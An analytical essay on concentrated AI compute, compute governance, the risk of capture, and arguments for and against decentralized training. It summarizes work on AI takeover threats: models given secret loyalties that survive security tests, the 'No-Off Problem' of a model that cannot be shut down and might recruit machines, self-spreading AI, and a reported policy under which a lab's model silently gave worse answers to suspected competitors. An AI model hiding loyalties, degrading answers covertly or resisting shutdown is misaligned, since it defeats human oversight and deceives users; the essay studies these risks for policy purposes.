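# Concentrated AI compute, the danger of capture, and the case for distributed AI

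## What AI compute is and why it gives a few actors control

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Almost all of it comes from specialized chips in large data centers, and a few companies make the chips, own the data centers and rent them out. Anyone who wants to build a model as capable as those of the frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others) has to buy or rent from these companies. Some governments have therefore begun to regulate AI through its hardware. Advocates of decentralized AI worry that whoever can regulate AI this way can also control it for other purposes.

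### Training, running and weights

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text in tokens (fragments about as long as a short word), has it predict each next token, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. After trillions of tokens, the parameters reach useful values, called the model's weights. Inference means running the finished model on new text without changing its weights.

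Researchers measure this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and for a language model the training total is easy to estimate:

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from adding the roughly two operations per parameter needed to pass one token through the model, a multiplication and an addition, to the roughly four needed to work out the adjustments. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is modest by current standards, therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, training the model would take about 500 years on one H100 and under three weeks on ten thousand.

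In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips. Developers spent more because a model's score on its training task improves smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size grow, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. Better algorithms help too, but they do not allow a lab without chips to compete at the frontier.

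### The supply chain

The chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear soon. ASML also cannot quickly make more machines. It had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need. ASML had planned to add 30% to its capacity in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028, but according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026), it warned that it could not keep up with AI demand.

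TSMC, in Taiwan, depends on those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, which other companies design. Sastry and colleagues put its share of contract manufacturing for the most advanced generations of chip at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. That figure is six years old, so it is only a rough guide.

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, but its share depends on which chips one counts. Sastry and colleagues gave it over 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors, the type of chip it sells. Its share is lower when the count includes the other types of AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, puts Nvidia's share at over 60% of total AI computing power, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives about three-fifths.

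Nvidia's share may fall further. Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (November 2026) relayed an estimate by Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, that Nvidia took as much as 83% of AI chip revenue between 2023 and 2025, but that its chips make up only 39% of the future compute for which labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts. That would weaken Nvidia's position but do little to spread control, because Google and Amazon design much of the alternative hardware and also own vast data centers, so each would control two steps of the chain.

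Ownership of the finished chips is also increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total. These estimates convert every type of chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak speed.

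At the end of the chain stand the labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five of the largest:

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies, nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
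| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies, nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly SpaceXAI itself |

The last column shows that OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models in the world, rent their compute. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google sells a competing model. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from xAI, another competitor. A lab can be very powerful in the market for models and still depend on a rival's willingness to keep the machines on.

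Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that these five labs together use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to smaller developers, to running models that anyone can download, and to uses such as choosing what people see on Instagram. The paper illustrates how this could change. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Spending on chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing at this pace, so the illustration is not a forecast. Still, the trend is toward fewer companies controlling compute.

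### Why compute suits oversight, and whom else it suits

Sastry and colleagues argued that regulators can govern AI more effectively through compute than through its other ingredients, because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large clusters are hard to hide. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and OpenAI's fleet had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Facilities on that scale need permits and grid connections, and most are easy to find on satellite images. The images don't show what the chips are computing, so a regulator needs the data center's operator to keep records of that and hand them over.

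Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever possesses one can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip's capacity is also limited, so one customer's use leaves less for others. Published data and algorithms have neither property, because people can make perfect copies of them. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s.

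Compute can be measured because officials can count chips and the speed of each type is public. A law can therefore tie duties to a number of FLOP, whereas nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team. Concentration makes compute easier to control, because a regulator has only a handful of companies to deal with and a developer that loses access to one of them has few alternatives. Of these properties, concentration is the most likely to fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough to govern AI through hardware is getting shorter, while the more ambitious technical measures still need years of development.

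Sastry and colleagues think a government could use these four properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence which systems get built and by whom, and to enforce rules. The properties don't depend on the motives of whoever uses them, so they would also give a government with bad intentions power over the industry. An agency that can locate every large cluster to look for dangerous training runs could also find the cluster of a company that has angered a minister, and a cloud provider able to cut off reckless customers could do the same to its competitors.

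A control point is a place in the supply of AI where one or a few actors can see, permit or stop what others do. Capture means using a control point to serve the ends of its operator, or of someone who has gained influence over the operator, instead of its stated purpose. Critics raise this risk, and Sastry and colleagues also list concentration of power among the dangers of compute governance and ask for legal and procedural safeguards. It is an open question whether safeguards can work well enough to allow oversight without capture. If they cannot, the next question is whether spreading compute among many owners would protect people from abuse of power or mainly remove a means of stopping dangerous AI.

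Supporters of decentralized AI and researchers who focus on regulation largely agree on how important hardware is. Toth and Oprisa (2026) write in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier." They work at Spheroid Labs, a company developing a decentralized training network, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. But Sastry and colleagues, who focus on regulation, also call hardware the key factor in who has been able to build leading language models.

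### What control over chips reaches

A control point works very differently for chips that train models, chips that run them, and model weights, but discussions of AI hardware often don't distinguish the three.

Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips that work as a single machine for weeks, constantly exchanging results. Compute suppliers have the most control at this stage, because a developer cannot easily do without a large cluster and only a few companies can supply one.

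Running a model often uses the same kinds of chip as training, but fewer of them have to work together. One copy of even a very large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and separate copies don't need to communicate. The 70-billion-parameter model above uses about 140 billion FLOP to process a single token, which is very little, but after 45 trillion tokens, running the model has used as much compute as training it did. Popular services reach such volumes, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models and half to research and training. An authority with influence over the data centers could therefore shut down a service with millions of users, though it would have great trouble finding a single copy running in someone's office.

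A model's weights are a file. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. If the developer publishes that file, making the model open-weights, or if a thief copies it, no chipmaker or cloud company can take it back. But someone who has the file still has much less than a lab does. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running a model at scale takes specialized compute, usually in centralized clusters, which most people can't afford. They conclude that publishing weights is not the same as spreading capability on a large scale, and that access to compute remains a point where governments can intervene.

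### Distributed and decentralized training

A few actors have somewhat less control over training if a developer no longer needs all the chips in one building. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways to train without putting all the chips in one place, which policy discussions tend to treat as one.

Distributed training splits a training run across several distant data centers while one organization coordinates it. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. A major reason is electricity. The largest runs of 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and several medium-sized sites are easier to power than one enormous site.

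Decentralized training uses compute that many independent parties contribute, and is meant to work without a central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. According to them, no training protocol had become fully decentralized by mid-2025, because somebody still ran a server that combined the results or an organization still assigned the work.

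Distributed and decentralized training are easy to confuse because both rely on the same methods for training with little communication between sites, but their effects on who holds power are close to opposite. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to help the leading companies get around local limits on electricity and so reinforce their dominance. The chips are in more places, but the same company can still start or stop the run, and a government still knows which company to contact. A fully decentralized run would have no such company, so a government that wanted to halt it, for good or bad reasons, would have nobody to give the order to.

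## The decentralist case: compute that no one controls as a check on power

Decentralists hold that AI should be trained and run on compute that no single party controls. They include startup founders, crypto investors, an open-source educator and a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, and they disagree about a good deal. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, but their texts together support this version of it:

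1. Whoever controls the compute behind advanced AI controls who may build it and use it.
2. Control points built for safety end up serving other purposes, because their operators change and the powers outlast the reasons for creating them.
3. Promises and laws restrain powerful people less reliably than a physical inability to stop others.
4. Compute spread over many owners and many countries would create that inability.
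5. Compute that many parties own is therefore a structural check on power, comparable to the separation of powers in a constitution.

### Access at someone else's pleasure

The decentralist argument starts with the cost of training. *GPT@home*, a manifesto by Gensyn, a startup building a network to train models on other people's machines, estimates that OpenAI spent over $3 billion on training in 2024. If the trend of the past decade continued, the largest runs would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and need the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, over eleven times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Very few companies could pay for that, so control of AI would end up "in the hands of a small few."

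Alexander Long, who runs the decentralized training startup Pluralis Research, expects an oligopoly for the same reason. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) gives the example of AI tutors. If every school in the country used the same model, students would lose nothing when they asked it to explain integration by parts. But if they asked whether oligopolies are a bad thing, they would get an answer shaped by one company using secret training data, whereas earlier students would have encountered several competing textbooks and teachers.

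People outside the crypto world also expect concentration. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that AI systems keep getting bigger and moving into larger data centers, the reverse of what happened to computers after the 1970s. It calls concentrated power a possible "default path."

In June 2026, after a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for everyone, Jake Brukhman, the founder of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, said of users, "Their access to AI is at will." He meant that they have access only as long as companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and the government that can pressure them, allow it. The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* reported the remark, which he made on a panel.

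All this is more convincing about frontier models than about open-weights models, which people with enough chips can already run without permission.

### Why decentralists distrust powers created for safety

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the most detailed version of the second premise. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from the same year that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licenses to develop them. His argument goes roughly like this:

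Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But people inside the company that built it still have the full model, which can do far more than the service. If AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get a full model, whether by training one, stealing one, or seeking a job at a company that has one or an agency that decides who may have one. A licensing board would be an obvious target for capture, because it would have the final say over who builds the most powerful technology in the world and would possibly be the most powerful group in the world.

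Howard would rather not have the licensing board whether or not AI progress levels off. If it does, he argues, strict regulation is unnecessary and at worst lets incumbents capture a valuable market. If it doesn't, regulation creates a difference in power so large that he expects it to lead to violence or subservience.

Howard's argument is weakest on the first future, which he treats as a choice between modest AI that ordinary liability law can handle and AI powerful enough to unbalance society. A model could fall in between, too weak to make its owner a ruler but good enough to help someone attack a hospital network. A temporary restriction on such models might prevent harm without creating the tyranny he fears. Parts of the essay are also out of date. Howard thought any large company could build a frontier model for about $100 million, but a new one now costs billions. He also urged legislators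 to take their time, partly because of a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, which now looks far too low. The rise in cost strengthens his worry about concentration, but it weakens his claim that restrictions are futile because so many organizations could train their own models.

Howard mostly describes ambitious people moving toward power. Other writers start from the fact that officeholders change. Jordan Fisher's *Liberty by Design* tells readers to assume that they will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and to design AI governance so that democracy would survive it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, writing about the US government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic earlier in 2026, concluded that officials have far more leverage over AI companies than people had realized. A president who wants to punish a lab doesn't need an AI law,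 because the federal government also controls permits for the new power plants that data centers need. Patel's example supports the claim that governments repurpose their powers, but it also means that a government without an AI regulator would still have plenty of older powers it could use to punish labs.

Long also objects on behalf of foreign users. A few large countries host the frontier labs, so their governments decide what the models may do, and most of the people who use the models can't vote in those countries. The objection holds for these users even if the operator never changes, because they didn't choose it in the first place.

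### Promises against physical limits

Long's example of a broken promise is OpenAI's ban on military uses of its models, which the company removed in January 2024. In Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Brukhman argues that a network of millions of laptops, phones and servers around the world can't be "outspent, sanctioned, or seized" as a data center can. Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR, wants the same protection for running models. He told The Defiant that he would spread inference over a network open to any machine and encrypt users' questions, with secure hardware proving that each machine had done the work correctly. A censor would then have no operator to pressure and couldn't read the text.

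Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, offers a more general theory, which other decentralists often cite in a simpler form. He first set it out in "My techno-optimism," an essay that Fortune (2023) described as his response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He calls the program d/acc, with "d" for both "defensive" and "decentralized" and "acc" for acceleration. Returning to the theory a little over a year later in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that a decentralized or democratic society "thrives best when defense is easy." In his example, people on islands or behind mountains can be open and tolerant, while people on an open steppe must conquer or risk being conquered. He wants inventors to make the world easier to defend.

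This theory supports the third premise, because a mountain protects people whatever their neighbors have promised. It also puts a condition on the fourth. When defense is hard, Buterin expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest, so spreading a technology that favors attackers would not protect anyone for long. He distinguishes his view from decentralized acceleration that ignores defense. His theory does not settle whether widely shared AI compute would help defenders more than attackers, which is a question for evidence.

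### What each of them would build

Long offers the most detailed design and begins by explaining why volunteers are not enough. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated computer time, peaked in March 2020 at about 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10^18 operations a second) from over two million devices. Meta planned to buy 350,000 H100 chips in 2024 alone, with a combined capacity of about 350 exaFLOPS. By contrast, Bitcoin pays people to run the machines that secure its ledger, and in 2022 those machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average, roughly seventy times what Meta's chips would draw. Long concludes that a network that pays its contributors could gather far more compute than any company.

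This comparison has limits because Bitcoin's machines perform a single kind of calculation and cannot train a model. Their electricity use is evidence that people will plug in hardware for money, but we can infer little from it about how well that hardware would work together. The labs have also grown, and Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts is now only about nine times the capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

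Under what Long calls Protocol Learning, contributors earn a share of the model in proportion to the compute they supply. The share takes the form of credentials that let the holder use the model or sell access to it. Each machine stores only a fragment of the weights, with spare copies elsewhere in case it drops out, and assembling the whole model would take at least as much compute as training it again. If anyone could extract the weights more easily, a company could run the model more cheaply in a data center, the credentials would be worthless, and contributors would have no reason to supply compute for training. To deter people from submitting made-up results to collect the reward, contributors could put down a deposit. Other participants would recalculate a sample of the work, and anyone caught cheating would lose the deposit.

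No system had all these properties when Long wrote, but he thinks the remaining obstacles are engineering problems. He expects that small countries could own part of a frontier model without building their own data centers, and that labs would have less reason to race because the best models would come from pooling. He also thinks that letting users see the training data and methods would remove the whole risk of hidden bad behavior. That claim is too strong, because some of the hidden behavior he has in mind emerges in training without anyone intending it, and knowing the data and methods doesn't reveal what will emerge.

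Howard takes nearly the opposite position on the weights and wants developers to publish them, so that security experts and everyone else can study the most capable models and use them to defend themselves. Governments would regulate how people use models. They would set rules for high-risk applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect vulnerable equipment such as DNA printers. Long considers it unsustainable to give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, another organization working on decentralized training, publish their models' weights, so they are closer to Howard on this point.

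| Who | What they propose | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Paid contributors jointly own a model whose weights nobody can extract | Runs Pluralis, which is developing this |
| Gensyn | A network that draws on all the world's devices and lowers the cost of training | Sells the network |
| Brukhman | Decentralized training, paid for by tokens that carry a share in the model | CoinFund invests in decentralized AI companies |
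| Polosukhin | Private, encrypted inference on an open network | Co-founded NEAR, whose token was worth about $2.9 billion in June 2026 |
| Buterin | Faster development of technologies that favor defense and don't need a central authority | Co-founded Ethereum; no specific stake in AI training |
| Howard | Published weights, with regulation of uses | Teaches AI and writes open-source software |

The people in the first four rows would make money if others accepted the argument, and some of them are connected to one another. The Defiant lists Pluralis, Gensyn and Prime Intellect among the startups that CoinFund and others back. Long thanked Brukhman's account for comments on a draft of his first essay on the subject. Brukhman was praising a company in his own circle when he called Pluralis the only decentralized project with a credible business model, in a post that Live Bitcoin News summarized.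 The June 2026 order also benefited holders of the token of Bittensor, a decentralized AI network, which rose by as much as 30% within twelve hours.

A financial interest in decentralized AI doesn't make the argument for it wrong, but doubts from investors who would profit from it deserve attention. The Defiant quotes two such investors. Jesus Rodriguez, who founded a crypto data firm and has built and sold AI companies, accepts the idea but thinks the products are bad. Haseeb Qureshi of the venture firm Dragonfly thinks crypto will mostly help people run existing open-weights models privately. He says that what matters is "self-sovereignty and censorship resistance," and that decentralization is only one way to achieve them. Both doubt that decentralized networks can match the labs.

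### How far the constitutional analogy goes

Spreading chips among many owners lets people keep using AI after one authority has told them to stop, much as closing one newspaper doesn't silence the others when the press is free. This is a real check on censorship. It is a weaker check on a government or company that uses its own AI to do harm, because the other owners have no veto over what it does. Under a constitution with separated powers, by contrast, a court can strike down a law and a legislature can refuse to fund a war.

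Long's design includes something like a constitution, because the owners vote on changes to the model. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) called for an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned, maximal utility competitor" to the big labs. Five months later, *Protocol Learning* also promised that community oversight would stop people from modifying the model for harmful ends. A community that can do this is itself a control point, and what it permits depends on who has the votes. Long concedes that participants with more compute have more influence, and notes that big data centers can join the network too. If the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute joined, they could outvote the people contributing laptops, unless the network had first attracted an enormous amount of consumer hardware.

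Long considers what he calls the No-Off Problem the most serious long-term risk of his own proposal. A lab's managers can cut the power to a dangerous model, but a model on a decentralized network keeps working as long as enough machines remain to hold all its fragments, and the machines' owners earn money by keeping them on. As an emergency measure during training, Long suggests that outsiders could join the run and deliberately submit bad results, forfeiting their deposits. This works only if the network's checks are imperfect, and a government that simply disliked the model could do the same. If the checks were close to perfect, the remaining option might be to physically disrupt the communication network.

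According to Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Alex Chalmers draws on the history of political thought to argue that decentralization works only within a framework that coordinates local actors, sets their limits and steps in when things go wrong. On that view, a constitution has to come first, and compute that nobody can control cannot replace it.

### The same diagnosis, other remedies

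Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, shares most of the diagnosis. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he discusses a 2026 policy under which Anthropic's model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski was less troubled by the policy than by Anthropic's belief that "the decision was theirs to make." He thinks many lab leaders are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system," which is close to the decentralists' third premise.

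His remedy is a research commons, an institution between universities, industry and government with public and philanthropic money, enough compute to work at the frontier, and access to the most capable models. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest labs, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers toward ideas the labs overlook. The commons would give more people a say in how AI develops, but it would not make control of compute physically impossible, which is what decentralists want, because its compute would presumably sit in data centers that depend on a government's money and goodwill.

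*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in more detail how concentrated AI could destroy a democracy. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed other people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty that survives security tests and emerges after the military has deployed them. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to systems that surpass humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

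This is a more specific danger than most decentralists describe, and the report proposes checks inside the institutions that hold the power. Labs should enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and give several parties access to their best systems. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the labs more closely and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers partly resembles decentralism, since no single supplier could corrupt everything. But the plan needs identifiable labs to audit. A network without an operator would have none, although it would also deny a would-be dictator exclusive access. Fisher similarly argues that a government that automates its military and executive should strengthen the checks on them at the same time.

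Decentralists would answer that the people running a coup would also appoint the auditors. This objection is stronger against a single national regulator than against a system in which courts, legislatures, rival companies and foreign governments can each conduct their own inspections.

### Which premises are facts and which are values

Three of the premises are empirical. Whether control of compute amounts to control of AI depends on how much people can do with the weights and chips they already have. Whether safety powers drift toward other uses has to be judged from the record of particular governments and companies, and a few bad cases would show that drift happens but not that it is the rule. Whether scattered compute could resist a determined state, and train models good enough to matter, is a technical and political question, and proponents have so far offered more projections than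 results.

The third premise combines a factual claim about how often laws and promises fail with a value judgment that those failures justify preferring a physical limit. That preference is a value judgment because the limit constrains a legitimate court as much as a dictator.

The conclusion about a structural check also depends on a factual question, whether such a network would restrain anyone. Calling the check worth having requires a judgment about which danger is worse, a captured authority that can stop AI or a dangerous AI that nobody can stop. Howard acknowledges that his alternative is a risk, "the risk of believing in the power and good of humanity and society," and people who agreed on every fact above could still disagree about whether to take it.

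## The replies: spreading compute spreads danger and may not check power

Critics of decentralized AI often agree that whoever controls compute could abuse it. But they argue that spreading compute would also spread dangerous capabilities, that it would do little to check the power of the frontier labs, and that nobody would be accountable for the resulting models.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

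The proliferation argument starts from the fact that training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Peter Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep the option of halting AI development. To stop anyone from training a dangerous model, governments would have to watch a limited number of large clusters, but once somebody has trained it, they would have to watch every cluster that could run it. They could order the model deleted, but nobody knows how to prove that no copy survives. Training puts copies on many chips, and the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte.

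Barnett therefore wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them toward cloud services, which is almost the reverse of what decentralists want. But Barnett asks how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, while decentralists worry about how governments would use that power.

Decentralized training also makes it harder to test a model before outsiders get it. In the simplest methods, each participant trains a full copy, so strangers have the weights before the run ends. A company training its own model can finish testing before it releases the weights. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weights GLM models, had security partners test GLM-5.3 before it offered wider access, and published the weights last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the AI safety organization Concordia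 AI, recommends this kind of staged release because publication is irreversible. A few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and the model itself can generate those examples. One skilled team can then publish the altered version for people who couldn't have made it.

The danger of spreading compute depends on what the models can do. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked backward from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. In biology and chemistry, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting lab work, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. That is still some way from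 producing and releasing a pathogen, but the reports that labs publish with their new models now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026).

In October 2026, disclosures of critical software flaws came so fast that the month became known as Black October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment AI's cyber risks started to materialize. The exponential rise in recorded flaws is good evidence that AI can find them. It is weaker evidence about what criminals can do with open models, because security teams and closed models find flaws too, and Lee's attacks took place in a controlled test.

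Decentralists answer that defenders get the same models. A hospital or a small software project can run an open model on its own machines, search its code for flaws and adapt the model to its needs without depending on an outside company. But in the Firefox test, the browser's developers had already found and fixed the flaws, and users didn't have the fixes. Better models help defenders write more fixes, but each published fix can show an attacker with an older model where to look, so defenders need faster updates as well as better AI.

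### The "no off-switch" problem

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still ask data centers to stop running the model at scale. Kryś and colleagues expect that a true peer-to-peer network, in which machines coordinate directly with one another, could remove that option too.

This is the No-Off Problem that Long concedes in his own design. How hard a shutdown would be depends on the number of spare copies. Suppose a network splits a model into 100 fragments and stores 20 copies of each, every copy on a different machine. If each machine has a probability p of leaving, independently of the others, the model survives with this probability:

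(1 − p^20)^100

The redundancy that protects the model from censors makes it just as hard to shut down in an emergency. If half the machines leave, the model has about a 99.99% chance of surviving. If 80% leave, it has about a 31% chance. It is almost sure to stop only if about 90% leave and the remaining machines haven't made new copies in the meantime.

Long thinks a sufficiently capable model could also influence people to add machines to the network. A shutdown would then also depend on newcomers turning down the chance to earn money. Barnett mentions a RAND report on last resorts against AI systems that spread by themselves, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. Barnett warns that even these might fail.

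All this is a forecast about a kind of network that did not exist when Long described it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their guide because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely. That finding is some reassurance about published weights, although Z.AI has an interest in publishing them. It is little evidence about a network whose owners earn money by keeping a model running.

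Long's design does have one safety advantage over published weights, because criminals can't remove the safeguards on their own computers if they can't extract the weights.

### Measuring the added danger

Another decentralist answer is that a model some way behind the frontier adds little danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, devised a test for such claims. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that society faces because of open models, compared with what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. Applying the test to a particular kind of misuse takes six steps:

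1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate how much of this harm would happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defenses.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of AI.
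6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Showing that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus, for example, doesn't establish marginal risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. An analyst would have to measure how much further attackers get with the model than without it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different misuses and found that six left this analysis incomplete. The findings of those six may be right, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had made society less safe.

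The answer also depended on the type of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people, because amateurs could easily make them with open image models on a laptop. They found a low risk from automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. That second finding describes early 2024 and depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep the better tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Those assumptions can no longer be taken for granted after the Firefox test and Black October.

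Any assessment of the danger from a model that a decentralized network trains today should account for what attackers can already download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Attackers would gain almost nothing from a network's model if it were weaker than the best open one, but they could gain a good deal if the network caught up with the labs. Attackers can also misuse closed models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

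A lag helps defenders only if they use the time, and in cybersecurity the lag has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Small increases in risk can also compound, as Tse and colleagues warn, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raised the number of successful attacks by 10%, the number would end up about 2.6 times as high, though no single release would look alarming.

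The marginal-risk test covers deliberate misuse, so it can't measure the no-off-switch problem. Kapoor and colleagues add that it doesn't anticipate unknown threats or weigh the risks of openness against the benefits. Decentralists care most about weighing the two, because they regard concentrated capability as a catastrophic risk in its own right. If a few people with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize a government, a fair assessment has to count the danger of restricting access as well as the danger of spreading it. But a low marginal risk wouldn't show that a decentralized model would prevent such a coup.

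### Whether pooled compute would be a counterweight

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, presented decentralized training as "a counterweight to the massive concentration of power" in AI. Kryś and colleagues doubt that it will overtake the large companies, which have far more chips and can quickly adopt any useful method volunteers develop.

The same method can nevertheless help volunteers more than data centers. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a machine takes four seconds to process a batch of data, and sharing the results takes one second inside a data center or 60 seconds over the internet. If the machines share after every batch, they spend 80% of their time computing in the data center and about 6% over the internet. If they share once every 500 batches, those shares rise to almost 100% and 97%. Useful computing time rises about fifteenfold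 for the volunteers and by a quarter for the data center, assuming that less frequent sharing doesn't make the training worse.

So the critics are wrong if they mean that better methods can't narrow the gap. But volunteers can remove this handicap only once, and after that the side with more and better chips has the advantage again. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites research suggesting that only around a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Compute is also concentrated geographically. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everywhere else.

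In *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger argues that training a frontier model over the public internet effectively doesn't work. This is too strong as a claim about training in general, since Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 that way and Nous Research has trained a model of similar size. Whether anyone can do it at frontier scale is an empirical question.

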